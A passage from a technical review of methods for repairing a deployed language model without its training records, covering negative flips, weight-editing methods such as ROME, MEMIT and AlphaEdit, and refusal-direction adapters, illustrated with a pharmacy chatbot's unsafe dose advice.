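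Repair methods differ in how much of the network they change. Whole-model methods train the entire network further, usually on added or specially chosen images. Layer methods solve a set of mathematical constraints to alter one part of the network or add a small patch network. Neuron methods search for the weights most responsible for the errors and adjust only those.

| Target | Methods | Usable on all five classifiers | Mean repair rate | Mean relative accuracy change | Mean negative flip rate (all items) |
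|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 3 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 0 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 5 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Of the 80 combinations of method and classifier, 17 produced no usable result. In ten, the method didn't suit the network or the data; one method, for instance, needs three fully connected layers in a row. Two more failed during repair. The other five, all using whole-model methods, reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The averages appear to leave these runs out, which makes whole-model repair look safer than it was.

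An operator without records would have to rule out several repair methods before starting. You et al. list six that need only the training data and the network, so an operator who has just the network can't use them. Five others need additional examples, and at least one of those also reworks the original training images. NeuRecover needs earlier checkpoints because it looks for a point in training when the model still got the failing item right. The remaining four need either a ranking of which errors matter most or a network simple enough for formal constraints.

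Only I-REPAIR, one of the methods that take additional examples, was designed for a missing training set. It finds the weights that affect failing examples more than correct ones and trains only those. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, it fixed 19.59% of the errors and had a negative flip rate of 7.36%, or roughly 135 images fixed and 368 broken out of 5,000. It also severely reduced accuracy on four of the five classifiers. This is a poor result for the method closest to the pharmacy's situation, although a lower learning rate or more correct examples might improve it.

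More drastic changes generally fixed more errors but also broke more. GenMuNN, a conservative neuron method, caused almost no flips, but it fixed nothing on four of the classifiers. Only 11 of the 63 usable combinations fixed more than 5% of errors without losing accuracy. No method combined strong repair with better accuracy while preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct answers. Averaging the old and repaired models' outputs reduced the side effects in the cases sampled. But if the repair were meant to fix a safety fault, such as unsafe answers to dose questions, the averaged answers would still depend partly on the unsafe model.

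We can conclude very little about language models from this evidence. All five classifiers are far smaller than the pharmacy's 7-billion-weight model. Every image also has one correct label, whereas a good answer about a refund can take many forms. You et al. found that repairs worked less well on the more complex networks, but the datasets changed along with the networks, so size may not explain the trend. Language models probably face the same trade-off between fixing and breaking, but the methods may well rank differently.

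### Predicting which answers will regress

An operator can't check every answer after a repair, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to have gone wrong. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested whether the models' own outputs could be used to identify those answers. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and treated the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a separate case. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, with two benchmarks for each.

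Some of their signals, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, need only one model. Others compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, uses the same formula as the test for matching public datasets to a fine-tuned model, but applies it to the new model's own answer. A high value means the new model assigns that answer a much higher probability than the old one does. None of the signals requires training data, so an operator who has kept the old checkpoint could calculate them all.

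Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a random negative flip above a random item that hadn't flipped, so guessing would score 0.5. No signal was best everywhere. On the main multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85. That test included only questions the old model had got right, which an operator can't know for live traffic. Over all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Comparisons between versions helped more often on programming and harder mathematics, and combining several of them rarely beat the best one.

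The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The clearest success was on a programming test for Gemma, where this reversed 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. They chose the signal after seeing the results, so an operator should expect a smaller gain. The pharmacy couldn't use this fallback for dose questions because the fault is in the old model, but it could use the signals to decide which refund and delivery answers staff should check first. However, the study tested only developers' general updates, not a small repair aimed at one behaviour.

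### Training against flips

Two papers from 2024 tried to prevent flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a developer replaces the base model under a task-specific adapter and retrains the adapter. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, yet 10.27% of all items flipped from right to wrong.

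The paper's method, MUSCLE, trains the new adapter a little further on the task's training data. Training pulls the adapter towards the new model's probabilities wherever the adapter already predicts the correct next token, and towards the old model's everywhere else. Flips in the Llama example fell by about 40%, to 6.10%, and accuracy rose to 79.53%. The gains were much smaller when the new model was far better than the old one, and flips rose slightly in one such case.

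MUSCLE is hard for an operator without records to use, because it needs the task's training data and the two models must share a tokeniser. It can also undermine a safety repair, because if the new adapter hasn't yet learned the safe dose, the method pulls it towards the old model, which recommends the adult dose. The pharmacy would have to leave dose questions out of MUSCLE training and use substitute data for the rest, a combination that Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test.

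FlipGuard suits a repair better. It works alongside preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers or from a scoring model. In the version for pairs, it checks whether the old model gave the better answer y a higher probability than the model in training does. If the gap exceeds a small margin, it adds a penalty:

L = L_preference − γ · log p_new(y|x)

Elsewhere the loss is unchanged. γ is kept small, usually 0.01, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the main training. Because the penalty favours only answers already marked as better, it shouldn't push the pharmacy's model back towards bad dose advice. FlipGuard needs the old model and new preference examples, but not the original training data.

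FlipGuard's results are hard to interpret because a flip means that a judge preferred the old model's answer, and the judges disagreed widely. On one general dataset, the flip rate after ordinary pair-based training was 24.1% according to Llama 3 70B, 39.9% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 55.9% according to a scoring model. FlipGuard lowered these rates to 20.6%, 31.9% and 46.7%. The same ordinary training had cut the model's score on school mathematics from 39.87% to 5.45%, and FlipGuard raised it only to 24.72%. A simpler version that applied the penalty everywhere reached 24.03%, so applying it selectively contributed little on that test.

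Later work has not settled on a standard method. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to keep the gap between the right class and the other classes from narrowing, since a small shift can change the answer when the gap is narrow. Other researchers have proposed averaging the old and new weights, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably prevent forgetting. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the flips when an operator replaces the search component that finds documents for a model, so changes outside the weights need the same tests.

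*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) may come closest to the pharmacy's problem. It teaches a model to decline image questions it can't answer, and sets the threshold for declining on held-out examples to limit how many previously correct answers are lost. The pharmacy could similarly decide in advance how many good answers about medicines it is willing to lose, then choose the most cautious setting that stays within that limit.

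## Editing facts and associations in the weights

Model editing is the most targeted repair. If the pharmacy's model stored the toddler dose in one identifiable place, the engineers could overwrite it without changing the model's answers about refunds and deliveries. Researchers have mostly tried this on single facts, such as which city a building is in. Their usual approach, locate-then-edit, finds the weights that supply a fact and computes a small change to them. It needs the weights, a program that runs the model and some public text, so an operator without training records can use it.

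### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers that represents the token. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, multiplying its list by a matrix, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying the result by another matrix, W.

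*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the weight matrix W as a memory. Its input is a key k, and its output is a value v = Wk. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value encodes what the model associates with it, including Seattle. An edit changes W so that the same key produces a different value. But all the associations share the same weights, so a change made for one key usually alters the values for other keys.

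To choose a layer to edit, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing. They run a factual prompt normally and record every internal state. Then they add random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. They repeat the noisy run with one state restored from the normal run and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks had a much larger effect at that token than attention did.

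Editors seldom trace each new fact and instead use a default layer for each model, such as layer 6 in GPT-J. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between tracing and editing results, so it would be sensible to try several layers and keep the one that tests best.

### Computing the edit

This work led to ROME (rank-one model editing), a method that needs a key, a new value and a formula for inserting the pair into W.

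For the key, the editor runs the subject's name through the model after several short random openings and averages the numbers that enter W at the name's last token. For the value, the editor leaves the weights alone and searches for a v that makes the model give the new answer when v replaces W's normal output. A penalty in the search keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit moves the tower to another city without turning it into something else. The new matrix is then

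W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying both sides by k cancels the fraction and leaves W'k = v, so the matrix stores the new pair exactly. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary keys, so it shows which directions those keys use and which components tend to be large together. Of all the changes that store the new pair, this one alters the matrix's outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by total squared error.

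Ideally the sample would come from the model's training text, but the editor may never have seen that text. Meng and colleagues instead ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys. Once C has been computed, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, so that the model could not already have learned the answers. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100.0% of prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, which should keep the old answer, the model gave that answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this neighbour score to 40.4%. After ROME inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described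 him as a physician in several contexts and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before.

ROME edits a model by adding the product of one column and one row to its weights, which leaves an unusually simple pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can help identify the edited layer. That could help an operator who inherits a model with undocumented edits, particularly if they have no unedited copy to compare it with.

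### How the choice of C distributes the damage

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, so that every key initially produces itself as its value. The edit should make k = (1, 0) produce v = (0, 1). For any other key x, the value then moves by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is (−1, 1), and the fraction determines how much of that change applies to x. If C is also the identity, the fraction is x's first component. If C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the fraction is x's first component minus half its second.

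| Key | Shift with C = identity | Shift with 0.5 off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Both edits store the new value, but they damage different keys. The off-diagonal entries mean that the two components tend to be large together in the sample, as in (0.6, 0.8). The formula protects such keys and shifts more of the damage to (0, 1), which the other edit didn't affect.

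A poor choice of C therefore measurably increases the damage. Compared with using the identity, using the C with 0.5 off the diagonal gives 25% less average squared damage if real inputs follow that C, but 25% more if they follow the identity.

The pharmacy's customers write short, misspelt messages about parcels and prescriptions, and Wikipedia contains little text like that. An edit using the usual C, estimated from Wikipedia, would protect encyclopaedic prose first. The engineers could instead estimate C from their substitute data, alone or mixed with Wikipedia. They wouldn't need correct answers, because C depends only on the inputs. This suggestion follows from the formula, but the main editing studies used Wikipedia, so there is little evidence about how much it would help.

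### Editing many facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K and the new values in a matrix V, and spreads the work over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to each layer as

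Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

ROME stores each new pair exactly, however much this changes the outputs for other keys, whereas MEMIT stores it less exactly to keep those changes smaller. In the two-dimensional example with C as the identity, MEMIT moves the output for k only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the shift in the output for (0.6, 0.8) also halves. Giving C less weight would bring the output for k closer to (0, 1) but change the outputs for other keys more.

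*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts how an edit Δ can change a weight matrix W. The matrix K₀ holds the keys that the edit should preserve. The method computes a matrix P that keeps only the directions those keys do not use, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Adding ΔP to W therefore leaves the values for those keys unchanged. A further term in the calculation penalizes changes that would overwrite earlier edits.

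If (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to preserve in the example, an edit confined to the direction perpendicular to it, (0.8, −0.6), can store the new value without moving (0.6, 0.8). (This ignores a small term that stabilises the calculation.) But the edit moves (0, 1) by (0.75, −0.75), further than either version of ROME does. If the engineers wanted to preserve (0, 1) as well, the two keys would span the whole plane, leaving no direction for the edit.

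Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and with that many keys, few directions are completely unused. The method therefore counts a direction as free if the preserved keys use it only slightly, which it defines as a corresponding eigenvalue below 0.01. This protects the sampled facts only approximately and gives no guarantee for inputs unlike them.

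### Why the customary tests looked so good

Papers on these methods often report success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked those figures with 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. They edited only answers that a model had got wrong, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

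The average hides large differences. ROME corrected 58.5% of the answers and MEMIT 55.2%, while a form of fine-tuning called FT-M did slightly better at 61.1%. WISE managed 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. Those two keep edits in added memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged. (SERAC, another editor that leaves the weights alone, works more like a wrapper.)

To find out what accounted for the drop in success, Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

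| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

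The usual test checks an edit with the same prompt that was used to make it. It also supplies the correct answer's tokens as the model generates, so a mistake in one token can't affect the next. It gives partial credit for matching tokens and cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. For ROME and MEMIT, removing the cut-off lowered scores more than changing any of the other features. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model produced the expected "April 1st" but went on to say that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

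This failure would be serious for the pharmacy. If the model gave the right dose and then the old one, a parent would read both, but the usual test would still count the edit as a success.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edited model can also repeat the new answer where it doesn't belong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, 2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In one example, the edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English. They then replaced "is" with "is not" in the sentence and counted how often the model still completed it with the edited answer, such as "English".

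On Llama-3-8B, this happened in 52–89% of cases on three datasets, depending on the method, but in only 4–8% on a fourth, so the paper's claim that every method collapses on all four is overstated. The main results also lack a score for the unedited model. The edits may not have caused all of these continuations, because a model that still associated the actress with French could correctly write that her mother tongue "is not English".

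The reverse experiment avoids that problem. Liu and colleagues edited in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English, then asked the models what it is. In 34–92% of cases across methods and datasets, the models gave the answer that the edit had denied. The edit seems to tie the subject to the answer without depending enough on the words between them.

After MEMIT edits on one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but, when asked, judged only 37.3% of the same statements true. An operator who checks only the sentence used for the edit could easily miss this discrepancy.

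On this evidence, editing in a warning such as "The paracetamol dose for a toddler is not two adult tablets" could make the pharmacy's model more likely to recommend two adult tablets. The engineers should instead state the correct dose positively and then test the negated forms.

### What repeated edits do to the rest of the model

Engineers who find one wrong dose will probably find others, and so need to make more than one edit. In 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested GPT-J over a long series of single-fact edits. The model's scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily, and it lost facts that earlier edits had added. It lost a little over a third as many of these added facts when edited with MEMIT as when edited with ROME, another editing method.

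Edits succeed less often when measured with realistic questions. After 1,000 successive edits, the six methods tested by Yang and colleagues averaged 9.3% success across three models. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other five about 3%. But FT-M scored poorly on locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, with 20.4% for Mistral-7B and less for the two Llama models. GRACE had perfect locality, but only about 2% of its edits worked. WISE had success rates between 6% and 20%.

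No batch size that Yang and colleagues tried brought any method above 30% at 1,000 edits, but MEMIT did best when they put all the requests into a single batch. A pharmacy with fifty corrections should therefore collect them and edit the original weights once. If it finds more errors later, it can go back to the saved original and apply the old and new corrections together.

AlphaEdit was meant to withstand long sequences of edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then continued to 10,000. On Llama-3-8B, the share of edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old fell from 99.3% at 2,000 edits to 49.0% at 5,000, about what random choice would give. On GPT-J, the share also fell to 48.3% but was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits. They could not tell whether this recovery was real, so the exact point of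 failure is uncertain.

General abilities declined too. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. A long series of factual corrections can thus unintentionally weaken safety behaviour.

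Two other findings matter even for a small number of edits. AlphaEdit had almost no effect on Phi-3 and worked poorly on Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are arranged differently from Llama's. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models could generate incoherent text despite excellent probability-based scores. Correcting a fault in the text-generation code seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones, and the researchers could not determine whether the editing was responsible.

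### Protecting the strongest directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for the collapse and a way to delay it. They break W into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the portion of the input along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a strength σᵢ and sends it out along uᵢ. Much of the model's performance depends on a few strong parts. When the researchers rebuilt Llama 3's feed-forward matrices from only the strongest parts, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model recovered 62.6% of its original performance on language-understanding tests. Random disturbances to the strong directions also did far more harm than equally large disturbances to weak ones. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strong directions gradually turned until they were almost at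 right angles to their original positions, and general ability collapsed as they turned.

Their remedy, REVIVE, works on top of an existing editor. It takes the change the editor has computed, expresses it in terms of the directions uᵢ and vⱼ, and deletes every component that involves a strong input or output direction. If m is the number of protected directions, what remains is

Δ_safe = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, for i > m and j > m

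where αᵢⱼ is the size of each component. REVIVE identifies what to protect from the weights alone, which suits an operator with no training records. The underlying editor may still need Wikipedia for its own calculation.

After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, MEMIT with REVIVE scored 95.6% on the edited facts and 84.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT alone scored 62.3% and 55.0%. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86.3% of their general performance, while AlphaEdit alone collapsed after 8,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also saw AlphaEdit decline, but more gradually. REVIVE also improved editing success and fluency in a run of 20,000 edits, but the main results for that run don't include general ability.

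This is a real advance on 2024, when a few thousand edits could ruin a model. But Zhang and colleagues used the customary measures of success, which don't show whether the edits work in conversation. Even on those measures, MEMIT with REVIVE still reduced the neighbour score from 89.7% to 62.2%. Few operators would need 10,000 corrections, so for most of them the failures on realistic and negated questions matter more than the number of edits a model can withstand.

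### Measuring locality without an answer key

The neighbour scores may miss much of the damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that locality tests are meant to show whether the model's behaviour has changed, but usually compare the edited model with a reference answer. Before any editing, Llama 3's answers matched the reference in only about a third of cases on ZsRE, a common test set. Another common test checks only whether the old answer is still more probable than one particular wrong answer, so it can miss a change to a third answer.

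To test how sensitive the measures were, they varied the weight that MEMIT gives to C by a factor of 10,000. The customary neighbour score on CounterFact barely reflected the resulting large changes in protection. It stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the share of unrelated prompts that kept the same most probable next token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

With MEMIT's usual settings and 2,000 edits in one batch, the model's top token stayed the same for 76.8% of unrelated CounterFact prompts and 46.0% of unrelated ZsRE prompts. The figures for AlphaEdit were 71.2% and 32.6%, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it leaves preserved knowledge untouched. WISE kept the top token the same for 97.7% of unrelated CounterFact prompts, but only 18.0% of its CounterFact edits succeeded.

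These figures probably overstate the harm, because a changed token isn't necessarily an error. An answer that begins "It is" instead of "The" may be just as good. But the measure needs no reference answers, so the pharmacy could run it over thousands of delivery questions and have staff check only the changed answers for negative flips.

### Whether a safety fault resembles a fact

Some safety faults resemble the facts in these studies. If the pharmacy's model gives an out-of-date number for a poisons helpline, the fact to be corrected has a named subject, a relation and one correct answer. Editing is reasonable to try here if the engineers check full answers, paraphrases and negated questions. They should also test the reverse question, because *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate associations, and an edit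 to one doesn't carry over to the other.

Dose advice is a much poorer match. The right answer depends on the medicine, its strength, the child's age and weight, and what the child has already taken. Forty medicines and five age groups would make 200 facts, before counting brand names or misspellings. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical knowledge, and nearly every answer about doses contains a number.

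The edit's position in the sentence creates another difficulty. ROME usually takes its key from the last token of the subject, and a language model processes text from left to right. In "How much paracetamol can I give my two-year-old?", the model reaches "paracetamol" before it has processed anything about a child, so an adult's question with the same opening words produces the same key. The new value would therefore have to contain the toddler dose in a form that later layers use only when the question mentions a child. The negation results make this doubtful, because edited models so often ignored the words around the subject. The edit might correct the overdose for toddlers but cause the pharmacy's model to give toddler doses to adults.

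The behaviour the pharmacy wants may be a habit rather than a fact. A safe model would ask for the child's weight when it is missing and send uncertain cases to a pharmacist, and no particular subject triggers this behaviour. *CounterMoral* (2026) tries to extend editing from facts to moral judgements. It applies ROME at the last token of the phrase that describes an action, which gives the edit a location when there is no named subject. But its main experiments used GPT-2 XL, and a judgement about one action is much narrower than a habit of asking for missing information.

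None of these studies tests a factual edit as a repair for unsafe advice. The case against using one for doses is based on how these edits work and on their failures with ordinary facts, but it is strong enough that the pharmacy shouldn't rely on them to fix its dose problem. A tendency that appears in many conversations, such as refusing or asking for more information, calls for a weight change computed from examples of that behaviour.

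## Changing a behaviour with a small computed weight update

Most research on such changes concerns the refusal of harmful requests. Methods designed to edit facts do little to change this behaviour. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) adapted one such method, AlphaEdit, to refusal by editing one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's refusal rate under attack rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%.

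The methods that work better compare the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of text and compute a weight change from the difference. None requires the original training data, but several require the base model, which the pharmacy may have identified by comparing weights.

### Estimating a direction

The list of numbers that represents a token in each layer can be read as the coordinates of a point. Once a safety-trained model has read a whole request, the points for harmful requests tend to lie to one side of the points for harmless ones. To find out which side, engineers run both kinds of prompt through the model, record the list at the last token and average each set. The direction v is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

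v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being questions in English, but leaves any accidental differences between them. If all the harmful prompts were long and all the harmless ones short, v would partly measure length.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, needed only 50 pairs of prompts for each of nine chat models. They tried different layers and kept the direction that most increased refusal of harmful prompts while hardly changing the answers to harmless ones. They then wrote that direction into the model's weights. Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on 550 harmful instructions rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 79.5% to 92.7%. Compliance with harmless instructions fell by less than two percentage points or not at all in seven of the nine models, but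 by 7.2 points in the smallest model. The harmless instructions were a random sample from Alpaca, and few of them resembled harmful ones, so the test could easily miss over-refusal.

A single direction captures only part of the behaviour. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

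### Adding the direction at run time or in the weights

Engineers can use v in two ways. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the first, run-time steering, in which the program that runs the model adds the direction to the internal state h as it processes text:

h' = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. The second way changes a weight matrix W whose output feeds into that state:

W' = W + λv(vᵀW)

For an input x, the edited matrix produces Wx + λ(vᵀWx)v. Since vᵀWx is the original output's component along v, the edit multiplies that component by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering, by contrast, adds the same amount for every input.

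A two-dimensional example with v = (1, 0) shows the difference. The steering adds 0.6v, and the edit uses λ = 0.2.

| Request | Original output | With steering | With the weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (3, 1) | (3.6, 1) | (3.6, 1) |
| Harmless lookalike | (1.5, 2) | (2.1, 2) | (1.8, 2) |
| Refund question | (−1, 2) | (−0.4, 2) | (−1.2, 2) |

Steering and the edit push the harmful request equally far towards refusal. Steering pushes the refund question just as far, while the edit moves it slightly away from refusal. The edit still pushes the lookalike towards refusal, because the lookalike's output already points partly along v. The edit also has nothing to amplify if fine-tuning has completely removed the part of the output along v.

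The weight edit is easier to deploy than steering. Sun and colleagues point out that an edited model runs like any other, while steering departs from the standard computation that fast serving software is built for.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) studies a situation close to the pharmacy's. An organisation wants to use a public fine-tune but doesn't know how its publisher trained it and can't afford to repeat the safety training. The base model is still available and has had its own safety training, so Han and Takahashi take the direction from the base and apply it to the fine-tune.

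They run about 6,000 harmful and harmless prompts through the base and compute a separate direction v for each layer. For a model with 1 or 2 billion weights, this takes a minute or two on one graphics card. In each layer they then calculate

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

for the two matrices whose outputs update the token's list of numbers, one in attention and one in the feed-forward block. Since v is a single column and vᵀW a single row, ΔW is the thinnest possible LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it holds 8,192 numbers.

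The operator can attach the file to any fine-tune of the same base and remove it later. Because the stored row vᵀW comes from the base, the adapter doesn't rely on the fine-tune's own matrix still producing an output along v.

### What fine-tuning lost and the adapter recovered

The main audit covers 14 checkpoints: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight relatives, and Qwen3-1.7B with four fine-tunes. Publishers had adapted them for uses including code, tool use and security work, and had trained some on harmful data. Han and Takahashi drew 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, used about 60% of them to estimate directions and kept the rest for scoring. They scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 on four measures, with higher scores better on each.

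| Measure | Llama base | Llama fine-tunes | With adapter | Qwen base | Qwen fine-tunes | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
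| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the average by 4.2 points for Llama and 7.7 for Qwen, mostly for reasons other than lost safety. General ability fell by more than nine points in both families, and the Qwen fine-tunes refused many more harmless requests than their base. The Llama group also includes the pretrained model, which never had the base's instruction and safety training. Excluding that model, the average Llama loss would be about 2.6 points.

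Han and Takahashi express the adapter's benefit as a share of the lost score:

recovery = (score with adapter − fine-tune's score) / (base's score − fine-tune's score)

This gives about 55% for Llama and 36% for Qwen, but the separate measures don't show that the adapter repaired those shares of the fine-tuning damage. On Llama, the refusal of harmful requests rose above the base's level, and this surplus made up for the lack of any recovery in general ability. On Qwen, the adapter raised a safety score that fine-tuning hadn't lowered, while the largest loss, in answering harmless requests, grew by another 1.9 points. If an operator's model already refuses too much, applying the adapter would make that fault worse.

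The measured loss in general ability is close to zero, but the test could hardly have detected a loss on Llama, where even the base model scored only 16.9 out of 100. Han and Takahashi call this measure a weak guide for the small models.

### Why each fine-tune needs its own test

The adapter made some fine-tunes worse, which the averages don't show. One Llama fine-tune gained 6.5 points, but three of the eight lost between 1.1 and 2.0. Two of those three had scored higher than the base before the adapter was applied, so they had little to recover. Han and Takahashi also measured the angle between each fine-tune's refusal direction and the base's, but it didn't predict which models would benefit.

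Part of the harm comes from the choice of harmless prompts. The standard recipe takes them from tests of over-refusal and general ability, and Han and Takahashi suspected that subtracting their average pulls the model away from good behaviour on those same tests. They replaced these prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions for two fine-tunes. The overall change went from −1.8 to +0.5 points for one and from +0.2 to +2.8 for the other. That is encouraging, but they tried the replacement only on these two models, which they picked because the first attempt had gone badly. The pharmacy could build one adapter from each kind of prompt and compare them.

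A stronger edit has larger side effects. One version, which used a single direction for all layers and λ = 1 instead of 0.2, raised the cyberattack score on the Qwen fine-tunes by 26.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 21.8 points.

The results were also weaker on larger models. Across four fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter recovered about 10% of the loss in the average score and reduced the score for harmless requests by 4.4 points. Across four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B, the average fell slightly (a recovery of −11%) because over-refusal and general ability worsened by more than safety improved. The pharmacy's model has 7 billion weights, so the 10% figure is probably a better guide than 55%.

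All these numbers depend on three language models that judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss. In one example, the majority labelled an answer harmful even though it began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist". The study has no human-labelled sample to settle such cases, and Han and Takahashi treat the size of each change as a rough indication.

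Such edits can also weaken a model's safeguards, and Han and Takahashi plan to release their adapters only after a review for misuse.

### SafetyLock and RESTA in the same test

Han and Takahashi ran two earlier methods on the eight Llama-3.2-1B relatives. SafetyLock, from 2024, adds safety directions at run time. RESTA, from the same year, adds a difference between two sets of weights. It starts with the aligned base and an unsafe copy of it, subtracts one from the other and adds part of the result to the fine-tune:

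θ_repaired = θ_fine-tune + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Han and Takahashi set γ to 0.5. The table gives each method's average change in points.

| Measure | SafetyLock | RESTA | Safety Direction Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | +5.8 | +5.9 | +8.5 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | +4.6 | +2.2 | +2.9 |
| Answering harmless requests | −13.8 | +1.6 | −2.1 |
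| General ability | −6.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | −2.4 | +2.3 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock did the most collateral damage, which fits the earlier example, where steering pushed every input towards refusal. It might have done better at a lower strength, since Han and Takahashi used one fixed setting for all eight models.

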